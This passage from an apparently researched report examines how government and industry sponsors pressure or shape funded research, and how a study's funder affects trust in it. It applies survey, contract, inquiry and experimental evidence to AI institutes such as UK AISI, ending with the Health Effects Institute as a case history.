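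Part of the work on topics could start without confidential data, because UK AISI's list of awards and most grant-holders' earlier papers are public. Researchers could use Myers's text comparison to measure how far each funded project is from its lead researcher's previous work, then do the same for a set of research council grants. If the Alignment Project's grant-holders moved no further than the others, the fund probably chose people already close to its agenda. If they moved much further, the next step would be to check whether the change came before they applied or during the weeks they spent with a sponsor.

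## Surveys and inquiries on pressure from government sponsors

Grant records rarely show what a sponsor asked for in a phone call or in comments on a draft, but several surveys have asked researchers about such requests. Most respondents evaluated social programmes or studied public health, and none of the surveys covers researchers funded by AI institutes.

### What researchers say sponsors asked for

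The LSE GV314 Group, in *Evaluation under contract. Government pressure and the production of policy research* (2014), surveyed academics who had recently evaluated policies for British government departments. The group, made up of staff and undergraduates at the London School of Economics, emailed 357 academics, of whom 204 (57%) replied. It asked whether the department had requested substantial changes to the findings of their latest report, meaning changes to how the findings were interpreted or weighted. Of the respondents, 33% reported one or two such requests and 19% reported more than two.

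Of the 89 academics who received these requests, 5% changed nothing, 20% did as the department asked and 74% compromised. So roughly half of all respondents altered a report at a department's request.

Compromising did not clearly make reports more favourable to the government. Among academics who compromised, 52% described their final report as supportive of the policy, against 46% of those whose department had asked for nothing, a gap that could easily be chance. Many wrote that they had given way on wording but not on substance. But "supportive" is a crude measure, because a report can stay critical overall and still lose its most damaging paragraph. One official demanded an extra analysis four days before the deadline, expecting it to flatter the programme, and then wanted it taken out when it did not. The researcher refused, but after several emails and calls a day from the department,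 the figures were removed from the executive summary, which is the part that busy readers see.

The clearest difference arose much earlier, from who set the research questions. When academics set them alone, 23% of reports supported the policy, compared with 50% when the department set them and 57% when the two worked together. The GV314 Group concluded that departments influenced results mainly at this stage. One respondent described an experiment in which the department would not allow a realistic control group, so the answer was "not worth having".

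The group could not compare similar topics without risking its respondents' anonymity, so it could not rule out that departments had written detailed questions for the programmes that were working best. The result is still a concern for UK AISI, because its sponsors spend weeks developing proposals with applicants.

In 2006 Yazahmeidi and Holman surveyed public health academics at 17 Australian universities, and 302 (46%) replied. The survey asked about "suppression events", which the blog post *Government attempts to suppress health research information* (2008) describes as cases in which a government agency prevented, obstructed, defunded or sanitised potentially embarrassing health information of legitimate public interest. *An end to suppressing public health information* (Holman, 2008) reports that 64 respondents (21%) said this had happened to their own research in the previous five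 and a half years. In nearly half the cases, the researchers thought the agency had acted because the work exposed failings in health services.

According to the researchers, the agency succeeded in 87% of instances. This looks far worse than the British result partly because of the definition. An agency that has "prevented" or "sanitised" a study has already succeeded, so failed attempts were less likely to be counted.

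*He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) asked researchers about a single study instead of their whole career. The team contacted researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve diet, exercise, sexual health or drug and alcohol use, and 104 replied. Seven questions covered the funder's behaviour, such as whether it had asked them to alter their conclusions to suit its interests. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one kind of pressure. The most common, reported by nine, was the funder's reluctance to see unfavourable results published. The survey did not ask what this reluctance led to, so its figures do not show how many attempts at influence succeeded.

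| Survey | Who replied | Response rate | What counted as pressure | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSE GV314 Group | 204 UK academics who evaluated policies | 57% | A request for substantial changes to the findings of their latest report | 52% |
| Yazahmeidi and Holman | 302 Australian public health academics | 46% | A government agency suppressing their own research in the past 5½ years | 21% |
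| McCrabb and colleagues | 104 authors of health trials in many countries | 50% | Any of seven kinds of pressure from the funder of one trial | 18% |

The British figure is the highest partly because it includes requests to fix honest mistakes.

McCrabb and colleagues also found that pressure was more common when the funder was a government agency with duties besides research (28%) than when it was a dedicated research agency (19%). No author funded only by industry or charities reported any pressure. The numbers are too small to rank funders, but they don't support the assumption that a government sponsor is neutral.

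### Why the true rate is uncertain

About half the people contacted did not reply, and they may differ from those who did. People have more reason to fill in a questionnaire if they have a grievance, and more reason to ignore it if they fear losing the next contract. McCrabb and colleagues calculated that the true share of authors who had experienced pressure would be 9% if none of those who did not reply had experienced it, and 59% if all of them had.

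Their sample also started from published trials, so it excluded any trial that a funder had blocked completely. The GV314 Group had the same problem because it found its academics partly through published reports. It also dropped commercial researchers because none had answered its early emails. Leaving them out matters for AI institutes, which buy some of their tests from companies.

Respondents' memories and motives also distort their answers. The Australian respondents had to recall more than five years of work, and a blocked paper is easier to remember than a softened sentence. They also judged why the agency had acted, without hearing from the agency. The GV314 Group acknowledged that academics have an interest in appearing to resist pressure even when they give in.

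The agencies might reply that they were correcting errors. A department often knows its own programme better than the evaluator does. Holman strongly criticised suppression but still wanted agencies to have 30 to 60 days to comment on drafts, because they can provide facts that change the interpretation. Pleger and Sager (2016) likewise argue that people who study contract research need to distinguish between types of pressure and influence.

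The reason a sponsor gives for requesting a change helps distinguish corrections from other requests. If an AI institute tells a team that it tested an outdated version of a model, anyone can check the claim, and the team should rerun the test. If the institute accepts the result but wants it left out of the summary, it is not correcting an error. The surveys mostly did not record sponsors' reasons, so they cannot show how many requests were corrections.

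Outside researchers may still have more freedom than government employees. McCrabb and colleagues cite a survey of Australian ecologists in which 34% of those in government reported suppression, compared with 5% of those in universities. Much of the reported suppression concerned internal communication and the media, where an employer has more control over its own staff than over outside researchers.

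### What contract clauses let a sponsor do

A sponsor with the right contract does not need to persuade anyone. Kypri (2015), in *Suppression clauses in university health research*, describes negotiating one with an Australian state agency in 2012. The grant was worth less than A$50,000 and would pay for a pilot of alcohol screening in a hospital. Kypri's team had proposed the project itself, in an open competition. The draft contract contained three clauses that the team would not accept:

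- **Approval.** The university could not publish anything arising from the project without the agency's written permission. The agency could therefore refuse for any reason, or just not answer. The clause covered "statements or any other information" as well as articles, so it also worked as a confidentiality clause and could have stopped a conference talk.
- **Ownership.** The agency would own all the intellectual property, which would give it a second way to control later use of the work.
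- **Termination.** The agency could end the contract at any time, with immediate effect and without giving a reason. It could have done so as soon as early results looked awkward.

The team offered to send the agency any paper 28 days before publication. The agency replied that the researchers could give up the grant if they disliked the terms. By phone, it told Kypri that this was the standard contract and that nobody had complained before. The university's lawyers called it "a nice clear contract" and left Kypri to decide whether to seek changes. After months of emails and calls, the agency accepted the 28-day arrangement and joint ownership, and deleted the termination clause, which it said had been left in from another contract by mistake.

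The agency never used these powers and gave them up when challenged. But Kypri could afford to lose the grant, because nobody's salary depended on it, and the subject was uncontroversial. A team that needed the money to keep a junior researcher would have been in a weaker position.

A delay clause that requires 28 days' notice gives the sponsor time to prepare a response, but the paper still comes out unless the two sides agree otherwise. Under an approval clause, the sponsor can stop the paper just by not replying. UK AISI's case-by-case rule for the Alignment Project could work like either clause.

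Confidentiality clauses need similar care in AI research. A developer can reasonably ask a team not to reveal details of an unreleased model. But if the contract defines confidential information to include test results, the developer can use the same clause to hide a finding that the model is unsafe.

It is unclear how common restrictive clauses are. When Kypri presented the case to about 50 alcohol policy researchers, people from Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Sweden and the UK said they had seen similar contracts, while several Americans said their institutions would refuse such terms. Australia's two main research councils impose no such restrictions.

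### The Sedley inquiry into missing British research

In *Missing Evidence*, Sedley (2016) tried to find out how much research British government departments had paid for but not published. Sir Stephen Sedley, a former Court of Appeal judge, led the inquiry for Sense about Science, a charity that campaigns for the open use of evidence and of which he was a trustee. His team used freedom of information law to ask 24 departments and two agencies for every study they had commissioned between July 2013 and July 2015.

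Only four of the departments, along with both agencies, supplied a full list. Several others, including the Home Office and the Treasury, replied that the information was scattered across too many files and would cost too much to find. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory estimated that the search could take up to 160 working days. Without a total, Sedley could not calculate what share of studies had gone missing, so the inquiry instead examined nine cases, most of which had been reported in the press.

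One case was a review of why more people were using food banks. A steering committee of officials approved it in June 2013, but the environment department did not publish it until February 2014. In the meantime, a minister argued that use had risen because there were more food banks and rejected a link with the government's benefit reforms. The review linked food bank use to immediate financial crisis, often related to changes in benefits. The department blamed the delay on quality checks. The researchers said the first peer review had been positive and that officials raised concerns about policy afterwards. Their contract appeared to let the department prevent publication without giving reasons.

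In another case, the researchers defended the delay. A team at the University of Sheffield had estimated that a minimum price of 45p per unit of alcohol would prevent about 625 deaths a year after ten years, against about 15 for a ban on selling alcohol below cost. The government published the study in July 2013, on the day it rejected the minimum price and chose the ban. A member of Parliament accused the health department of holding the study back. The researchers answered that they had agreed from the start to publish alongside the government's decision. The delay broke no agreement, but the public could not use the study to argue about the decision before the government made it.

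The Home Office had a stronger excuse for not publishing a study of forced marriage in 2007. The study advised against raising the minimum age for a marriage visa to 21. The home secretary said she and two outside reviewers had found unsupported statements and sampling bias in the first draft. The researchers revised the study and published it themselves. The government raised the age anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the change, partly because there was no robust evidence that it would deter forced marriages. Sedley thought the Home Office should have published the study together with the criticisms.

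Sedley found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed it. The most prominent reason was political timing, followed by confusion about peer review and about which rules applied. Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, emphasised disorganisation. The two explanations are compatible, because if a department keeps no list of its studies, it is hard for anyone to notice when it holds one back.

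The inquiry recommended a central register of commissioned research, a commitment in every contract to publish promptly, and publication of research no later than the policy that relies on it. It also recommended that weak studies normally be published with a critique. Jonathan Portes, a former chief economist at the Cabinet Office, warned that ministers would respond to stricter rules by commissioning less research, and proposed independent evaluation offices instead. Sedley replied that departments with registers were among the most active in research. This is weak reassurance, since those departments may have set up registers because they commissioned so much research.

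A year later, the government answered in the House of Lords that departments could already publish research on GOV.UK and that officials were making it easier to search (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 28th June 2017*, 2017). Better search helps people find published reports, but they still cannot use it to learn that an unpublished report exists.

### The Dutch justice ministry and its research centre

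The GV314 Group thought that research managers inside government helped protect academics from ministers and policy officials. The Dutch justice ministry had an institute of such managers, the WODC, which carries out studies and commissions others from universities and private firms. According to the minister's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2019), there were 669 projects over six years, and outsiders carried out 70% of them. According to a report published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2020), no other ministry kept its research centre in-house, and research institutes linked to other ministries were relatively well protected because they worked at a greater distance.

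In December 2017 the television programme Nieuwsuur made public an internal complaint by a WODC employee that policy officials had interfered in research on drugs. The three studies, listed in WODC (2018), concerned the rules for cannabis cafés and whether international law allowed a country to regulate cannabis. The minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, said the emails shown in the programme gave at least the appearance of attempted improper influence. In February 2018 he appointed three commissions.

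The first commission to finish examined how the ministry had treated the complaint. WODC Commissie III's *De melding terecht* concluded that the whistleblower had acted in good faith and on good grounds, and the ministry accepted that its procedure had been poor. The commission that checked the drug studies then found them honest, careful and reliable. The whistleblower called this unfair, according to the parliamentary answers in Van Nispen and Grapperhaus's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2018). The two findings can both be true, because officials can put improper pressure on a study that still turns out sound.

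The widest investigation is Onderzoekscommissie WODC II's *Ongemakkelijk onderzoek* ("Uncomfortable research", 2019). The committee interviewed dozens of people, surveyed researchers and officials, and examined the files of four projects. In its view, the ministry could influence what the WODC studied but not how. By that standard, it found that officials repeatedly tried to influence research improperly, especially on politically sensitive subjects, and that researchers kept having to defend their independence.

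More than a quarter of the WODC researchers who answered the survey had experienced unwanted influence in the previous two years, as had a similar share of outside researchers and members of the committees that oversee projects. Most attempts failed, but the commission thought it plausible that a few had succeeded, for example by getting researchers to change the question midway, switch methods, adjust a conclusion or postpone publication. It found no sign that this had happened on a large scale.

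The minister had the WODC's acting director ask the lead researchers of the four projects whether the influence had damaged their work. All of them stood by their reports and said the influence had not affected them. They knew the work best, but saying otherwise would have meant admitting a breach of scientific integrity to the body that had managed the research.

The ministry then changed the rules:

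- A regulation would give the WODC's independence a firmer legal basis, and the centre would move to a separate building.
- If policy officials and the WODC disagreed about a project's starting plan or who should carry it out, the WODC would decide.
- Officials could send comments to researchers only through the project's oversight committee, and political convenience could play no part in them.
- The WODC would appoint a chief science officer and the ministry a coordinator to make sure staff followed the rules.

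An independent adviser followed the reforms for two years and issued four reports, ending with the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Terug Naar Gezond Verstand en het Goede Gesprek*. In the second report, published by the Eerste Kamer (2020), WODC staff said that some policy officials understood their role well, some were too inexperienced to manage it, and some were "Machiavellian" and had cared little about the rules before or after the affair. The reforms concentrated on the WODC itself, and Grapperhaus later promised to examine whether external research needed further protection from unwanted influence.

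An AI institute is in a similar position when it manages grants for a ministry. The Dutch rule on comments would be easy to copy, although the commission had found that oversight committees missed some attempts to steer research and that officials on them sometimes did the steering. A written record of every comment, with the researchers' reply, would make such attempts easier to spot.

### Surveying researchers funded by AI institutes

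The Alignment Project's 60 awards would be a natural place to start a similar survey, but the sample would be small. If half the teams replied and five of those 30 reported pressure, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 58% by McCrabb and colleagues' method. To be informative, the survey would need to include several institutes and get a much higher response rate.

Anonymity would be harder to protect than in the British survey, because UK AISI has published the list of projects and a single detail could identify a team. A university could run the survey after the grants had ended and withhold individual answers from the institute. The survey should ask teams separately what the sponsor requested, what reason it gave and what they changed, and put the same questions to the sponsors. It should also include teams that dropped out or never published, since the surveys of published authors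 would have missed them.

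## Experiments on whether people trust research according to who paid for it

Readers can trust a study less because of who funded it, even if the funder never interfered. To measure this effect, experimenters ask people to rate the same study but randomly vary which funder is named. Because only the name changes and chance decides who sees which one, a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the name.

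### How doctors rated the same drug trial

Kesselheim and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They invented three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote summaries of trials in which each drug worked. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as blinding, sample size and length of follow-up. Each summary said the trial was funded by a large drug company or by the NIH, a US government agency, or listed no funder. Of the 503 American physicians they approached, 269 took part, and each read three summaries.

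Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog, quotes the main results. Compared with naming no funder, naming a company multiplied the odds that a physician would:

- rate the trial as highly rigorous by 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.87);
- have confidence in the results by 0.71 (0.51 to 0.98);
- be willing to prescribe the drug by 0.68 (0.49 to 0.94).

The last figure implies that if half of physicians would prescribe a drug when the summary named no funder, about 40% would when it named a company. The gap between company and NIH funding was wider, with an odds ratio of 0.52. If half of physicians would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34% would after a company-funded one.

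Rigour had a larger effect than funding source. Compared with a medium-rigour trial, a high-rigour one multiplied the odds of prescribing by 3.07 and a low-rigour one by 0.64. Naming a company as the funder therefore lowered the odds about as much as a drop from medium to low rigour. The physicians marked down company trials by similar amounts at high and low rigour, according to Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012), so they would still have been more likely to prescribe a drug after a high-rigour company trial than after a medium-rigour NIH one.

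Two features of the design may have inflated the effect of the company's name. The company-funded summaries also disclosed that the lead author had a financial tie to the company, so the ratings reflect both the funding and the tie. According to a post on the New England Journal of Medicine's blog, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the physicians also knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. Some may have been more sceptical than they would be in a busy clinic.

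Later experiments with doctors found weaker effects. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures greatly affected the doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked Dutch psychiatrists to judge a trial of an invented drug. Disclosing industry funding made no significant difference to how credible they found the trial. Neither result rules out a modest effect, but together they suggest Kesselheim's figures are at the high end for doctors.

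Peer reviewers, who read whole papers, may react even less. In a study reported by the trade magazine Lab Manager, disclosed conflicts of interest did not change reviewers' recommendations. According to Carnegie Mellon University, most of the reviewers strongly believed they could correct for a conflict, but even experienced ones usually could not describe an effective way to do it.

Economists seem to react more like Kesselheim's physicians. For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed economists and a representative sample of the American public. A conflict of interest reduced trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average, though the reduction varied a lot between types of conflict. The researchers counted professional and ideological stakes as conflicts, as well as financial ones. By that definition, UK AISI had a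 conflict when it invited research on debate, a safety method that its own chief scientist had helped to develop.

All of these experiments with invented studies measure first impressions. They cannot show whether company-funded research is sound, because there is no real research to check. They also provide little evidence of how experts' judgments develop over time. An official who reads a report on an AI model, questions its authors and sees another team repeat the test may end up largely ignoring the funder, or may become more suspicious of the funder.

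### Whether a public partner restores trust lost through a company

Members of the public have less knowledge than doctors for judging research, so they may rely more on the funder's name. Critchley (2008), in *Public opinion and trust in scientists*, asked Australians about stem cell research at either a university or a private company. They trusted the university scientists more, largely because they thought those scientists cared more about benefiting the public.

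Many projects mix government and industry money. An article from the Australian National University suggests that universities and governments protect trust in science by building platforms to fund and manage research jointly with industry. The Alignment Project is roughly this kind of platform.

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested whether mixing partners reduces perceived conflicts of interest. They told 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. Each person saw one of 15 combinations of partners, drawn from the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, a government agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit. In a second experiment, they asked another 627 people about genetically modified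 grain, with the Food and Drug Administration replacing the CDC.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fairly they expected the partners to behave, for example whether the partners would hide findings that did not suit them. The table shows how many points each partner added to or took away from the rating.

| Partner | Trans fats | Modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Company | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| University | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
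| Government agency | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Non-profit organisation | +0.41 | +0.27 |

The non-profit organisation made up for less than half of the loss, and the agency for none of it. These are averages over all partnerships, including those without a company. Among partnerships that included Kellogg's, those with the agency scored about 0.1 points higher on average in each experiment. In the first experiment, people were also slightly more willing to act on research that involved the CDC, at the same level of perceived fairness. The second experiment did not repeat this result.

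These experiments measure the average effect of a partner better than they compare particular combinations of partners. With about 35 people per partnership, they could reliably detect a difference between two partnerships only if it was roughly 0.9 points or more, which is as large as the entire drop from including Kellogg's. One of the seven fairness questions also asked whether the partners would slant their research to favour industry, which may have exaggerated the company's effect. The participants were paid online volunteers, who are more varied than students but do not represent the country.

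In a third experiment, Besley and colleagues asked people to explain their views. When Kellogg's was a partner, 69% of answers described its involvement as a problem, and 30% mentioned that the other partners might keep the company in check. A few people thought Kellogg's could easily manipulate the other partners, especially the CDC. Readers could have the same worry about an AI institute that depends on companies for access to their models.

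The same group then tested whether safeguards would help. In *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, 1,263 people read about partnerships that promised to keep funders at arm's length, to appoint an independent advisory board, or to publish all data. Including Kellogg's in a partnership lowered ratings by about a point or more on the same scale. The arm's-length rule raised ratings by 0.42 points and the advisory board raised them by 0.28. Publishing all data raised them by 0.17, but that increase could have been due to chance.

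In a second experiment, with 1,076 people, combining two or three of the safeguards did no better than using one. Even the best-rated partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's scored 5.20, below the 5.51 for the worst-rated partnership between Purdue and the non-profit organisation.

These experiments probably understate how much safeguards can increase trust. In the first one, even the comparison group read that critics had complained about conflicts of interest and that the partners were adopting a procedure to reduce them, but it was not told what the procedure was. The descriptions of the safeguards were also brief. Still, if the Alignment Project adopted a firewall, it should not expect one sentence about it in a press release to win over people who distrust AI companies, though the firewall might protect the research anyway.

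Passing company money through a body with a different name may also reassure the public, but that trust can fall when people learn where the money came from. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science*, a British survey of 1,580 people, found that people trusted the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World more than the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Their trust in the foundation fell once they understood that tobacco money paid for it. It is therefore safer for a pooled fund to name its companies prominently from the start than to risk a journalist reporting them later.

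### What people say when surveys ask them directly

In 2019 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people what would affect their trust in scientific findings. Industry funding would lower trust for 58%. Federal funding would make no difference to 48%, lower trust for 28% and raise it for 23%. The average effect of government funding was therefore close to neutral, but about half of respondents said it would change their trust.

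Experts may trust government-funded research more than industry-funded research. In a small poll by SciPinion, which surveys scientists, 62% of 93 respondents gave government-funded research one of the top two scores for trust, compared with 20% of 95 for industry-funded research.

In the Pew Research Center survey, 57% of people also said they would trust findings more if the data were public, and 52% said so if an independent committee had reviewed them. These results seem more promising than those of the experiments on safeguards. People may be poor at predicting their own reactions, or they may value open data in general but think it isn't enough when a company with a stake in the answer is involved.

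People outside the United States also often distrust privately funded research. *Beware of vested interests* cites large surveys in Germany, Sweden and Australia in which people found research less credible if it was privately funded or conducted at companies. In Britain, the science campaigning charity CaSE (2026) surveyed 8,000 adults and held focus groups and interviews. In the discussions, people trusted researchers as experts but accepted that they could be biased. They had mixed views of governments and politicians, so a British university team might lose some trust by appearing too close to ministers.

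In the United States, the reaction depends on politics. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, asked 1,005 Americans to choose repeatedly between pairs of invented scientists for a local advisory board. Working at a university instead of for the government raised a scientist's chance of being chosen by 9 percentage points. But only Democrats preferred university scientists to government ones, and Republicans favoured scientists from industry. Workplace mattered less when the profiles also gave the scientists' political parties. The experiment ran in March 2020, under a Republican president, and varied the scientists' employers, not their funders. But it suggests that adding a company to a public fund could reassure some Americans and put off others.

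Surveys about AI are less useful here because they usually ask who should develop or regulate it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 American survey in which people most trusted the military and university researchers to develop AI, and ranked government institutions below technology companies. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share who did ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Americans were almost evenly divided, and Republicans were more trusting than Democrats.

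*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in government by asking whether it was competent to manage AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, measured confidence in governments and in technology companies separately. Neither survey question shows whether people would believe a study that an AI institute had paid for. Someone who thinks officials are honest but not competent to manage AI could still trust a university study that those officials had funded. A fund backed by both governments and companies could take on the reputation of either.

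### Whether distrust of a funder is a bias or a reasonable inference

Kesselheim and colleagues worried that physicians were too sceptical of industry-funded trials. They thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, and that a sponsor has less room to influence the interpretation of a large, well-blinded trial. They gave the example of a large, well-designed trial of a new use for a common class of drugs. Many readers of a leading medical journal thought the trial did not justify changing their practice, and gave its industry funding as a key reason. If the trial was right, patients missed out on a useful treatment.

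The NEJM post defends the physicians. A summary cannot describe every decision in a trial, and even an eight-page article leaves many out. A trial can therefore look rigorous even if the company designed it to favor its own drug, for example by comparing that drug with a weak rival. The funder's name is useful evidence about the decisions readers cannot see.

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts that it can be rational to trust company-funded trials less, but doubts that anyone knows how much less. Examples of misconduct by companies do not show how much more common bias is in their trials than in others, and other funders may have conflicts too. Science-Based Medicine suggests that doctors may trust NIH too much, and points to weak studies funded by NIH's centre for alternative medicine.

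The right response to the funding effect depends on its cause, so the effect alone does not settle the argument. As an invented example, suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials give a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that do not. Half of the independent trials are then favourable, and a drug with a favourable result has an 80% chance of working. Suppose also that 64% of company trials are favourable, which makes the gap between company and independent trials about as large as the one in the Cochrane review of drug trials.

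If companies get the extra favourable results by making some failed trials look successful, whether or not the drug works, a favourable company trial implies only a 67% chance that the drug works, and readers should discount the result. But if companies run equally good trials and choose more promising drugs, the chance is 92%, and readers should trust a favourable company trial more than an independent one.

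Even in the first case, readers have no reason to discount a company's trial when it finds that the company's drug does not work. In this example, an unfavourable result implies a 20% chance that the drug works, whoever paid for the trial. An experimenter could therefore vary the result to help separate inference from prejudice. Readers who discount a company's study only when the result suits the company are reasoning from its interests, while those who discount it whatever the result may just dislike companies, although they could also suspect careless work.

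Kesselheim's experiment could not test this distinction because every trial in it had a positive result, and Besley's could not because the partnerships it described had no findings yet. Tijdink and colleagues varied the result, and the psychiatrists in their study found negative results more credible than positive ones. This could reflect a sensible suspicion that failed trials go unpublished, but the psychiatrists did not treat industry funding as a further reason for doubt.

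An AI developer usually does not want a study to find that its model is dangerous. If the developer helped pay for the study, readers therefore have more reason to doubt a reassuring result than an alarming one. When a government paid, it is harder to know which results to doubt, because the institute and the minister who oversees it may want different answers.

### An experiment on a state-run AI fund

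No experiment described here tested an AI institute. A useful one could give people a short report on whether an AI model's safeguards stop it from helping with a cyberattack, and vary:

- **The funder.** The report could name no funder, a research council, UK AISI, OpenAI, or UK AISI and OpenAI together. Comparing OpenAI alone with the pair would show whether public money restores trust, and comparing UK AISI alone with the pair would show what the company's involvement costs.
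- **The finding and the model.** The safeguards could work or fail, and could belong to OpenAI or to a competitor. Readers who reason from interests should be most suspicious of good news about OpenAI's model and bad news about its competitor's.
- **The company's contribution.** OpenAI could provide a fifth of the money, free computing, or access to an unreleased model. Readers may not see computing as a conflict of interest even if the researchers could not work without it.
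- **The safeguard.** Some reports could state that the company had no part in selecting or publishing the study. The comparison group should read nothing about conflicts or procedures.
- **The rigour of the test.** As in Kesselheim's experiment, this would show whether readers can still tell a strong study from a weak one when they dislike the funder.

This makes dozens of combinations. If the ratings varied as much as in the follow-up to Besley's experiments, the experimenters would need about 330 people for each version to reliably detect a recovery of 0.3 points between two versions. They would need fewer if they showed each person several randomly assembled reports, as Sonmez and colleagues did with scientists. They should also record political affiliation and repeat the test in other countries, because an American result might not hold for UK AISI or the EU AI Office.

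The readers who matter most to an institute are officials and AI researchers, who are too few to fill groups of that size. A smaller experiment could give them a full paper instead of a summary, let them question its methods, and ask for their judgement again a few months later.

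## Case history: air-pollution research paid for by regulator and industry

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit organisation in Boston, funds research on air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the industry it regulates, the world's motor manufacturers, have traditionally each paid about half of HEI's core budget. HEI has funded more than 390 projects, according to its *About HEI* page. It dates from 1980 and has worked under eight presidents, some of them hostile to the rules that its research supports. The Alignment Project also combines government and company money, but it is less than two years old.

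### How two opponents came to share a research funder

In the late 1970s, the EPA and the carmakers were fighting over emission limits and the studies behind them, including early work on carbon monoxide. Congress made this worse in 1977 by requiring manufacturers to prove that their vehicles did not endanger public health. The companies had to produce research that the EPA would not trust. In the slide talk *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, called the result "dueling, defensive science."

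Terry Keating, an EPA official, describes HEI's founding in a chapter of the *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000). Charles Powers, a vice president of the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA's work on vehicles, persuaded the heads of the car companies and the agency to pay for a separate institute. Each side contributed about $3 million a year. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired the board, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs joined it. Keating thought these names gave HEI credibility before it had published anything.

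### How HEI separates funders from studies

The process has six steps:

1. **Board.** The EPA and the industry must both approve the members of HEI's board, none of whom may work for a funder. Neither side can therefore fill the board with allies, though either could veto a critic.
2. **Committees.** The board appoints a research committee and a review committee without asking the funders. Members may not work for a funder or have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field, as HEI's president told Congress (Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*).
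3. **Questions.** Funders, other officials, campaign groups and scientists suggest topics. The research committee decides which to pursue and writes the call for proposals, on which funders may comment.
4. **Selection.** Outside experts score the applications. The research committee chooses among the best, and the board approves its choices.
5. **Oversight.** The research committee and HEI's staff follow each study. Outside auditors check studies that involve human subjects or that regulators are likely to use.
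6. **Review.** The review committee, which had no part in choosing the study, sends the final report to outside reviewers and writes a critique. HEI publishes the two together.

According to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), funders play no role in selecting, overseeing or reviewing research. HEI's newer programmes, on global health and on local communities, do not yet have their own review committees, but HEI plans to review their studies the same way as its other research.

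A separate review committee is useful because the people who chose a study may want it to look like a good choice. Researchers must also report every analysis they ran, including those that found nothing, and HEI can demand their data. These rules make it hard to publish only the analyses that suit someone. Researchers are also free to publish in journals.

HEI's researchers have less freedom in other respects. Their contracts let HEI shape the work, specify what they must deliver and make rival teams collaborate. A researcher who dislikes outside direction might find HEI more intrusive than UK AISI. The firewall moves control from the funders to HEI's committees and leaves researchers with little.

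### What the first outside reviews found

The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined HEI in 1986 and found high-quality research and no reason to stop the funding (*Air Quality Standards*, 1986). EPA and industry officials both considered the work credible and objective, but HEI had completed only 4 of its 49 projects, so they had very little finished research to judge. Their organisations also paid for the research, but because those organisations had opposite interests, their agreement is more informative than praise from one side.

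The audit also credited the EPA with getting $2 of research for every federal dollar. That ratio comes from industry paying half, so it doesn't measure how efficiently HEI spent the money.

HEI's research was weaker on relevance. The EPA considered at least 44% of it highly relevant to current policy, and the GAO thought more open dialogue between the EPA and HEI would produce more projects that both considered useful. In 1993, the National Academy of Sciences found HEI's work high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness. It recommended that HEI improve relations with its funders, look for funders outside the car industry and worry less about keeping contributions equal.

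Cash and colleagues described this trade-off between credibility and usefulness. HEI responded by expanding its board, studying pollution from other sources and starting to reanalyse other people's data. The reanalysis work led to its best-known project.

### The reanalysis of the Six Cities and American Cancer Society studies

In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. It relied heavily on two studies that had followed people for years and compared death rates between cities. The Harvard Six Cities Study, which tracked 8,111 people, found a 26% higher risk of death in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A much larger study using American Cancer Society data found a difference of 17%.

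The limits would be expensive, and only the original researchers had analysed the data. People in the dirtier cities may also have been poorer or had worse doctors. Other researchers could have checked this by examining the data, but the Harvard team had promised participants confidentiality and would not release their health records.

Congress, the EPA and industry all asked HEI to arrange a reanalysis. The original researchers gave HEI full access to their medical and pollution data, and an HEI panel picked an entirely new team, led by the statistician Daniel Krewski, to analyse them. The participants' records stayed private. Both sides had accepted HEI before they knew the result, which made it harder for the losing side to object to that choice afterwards.

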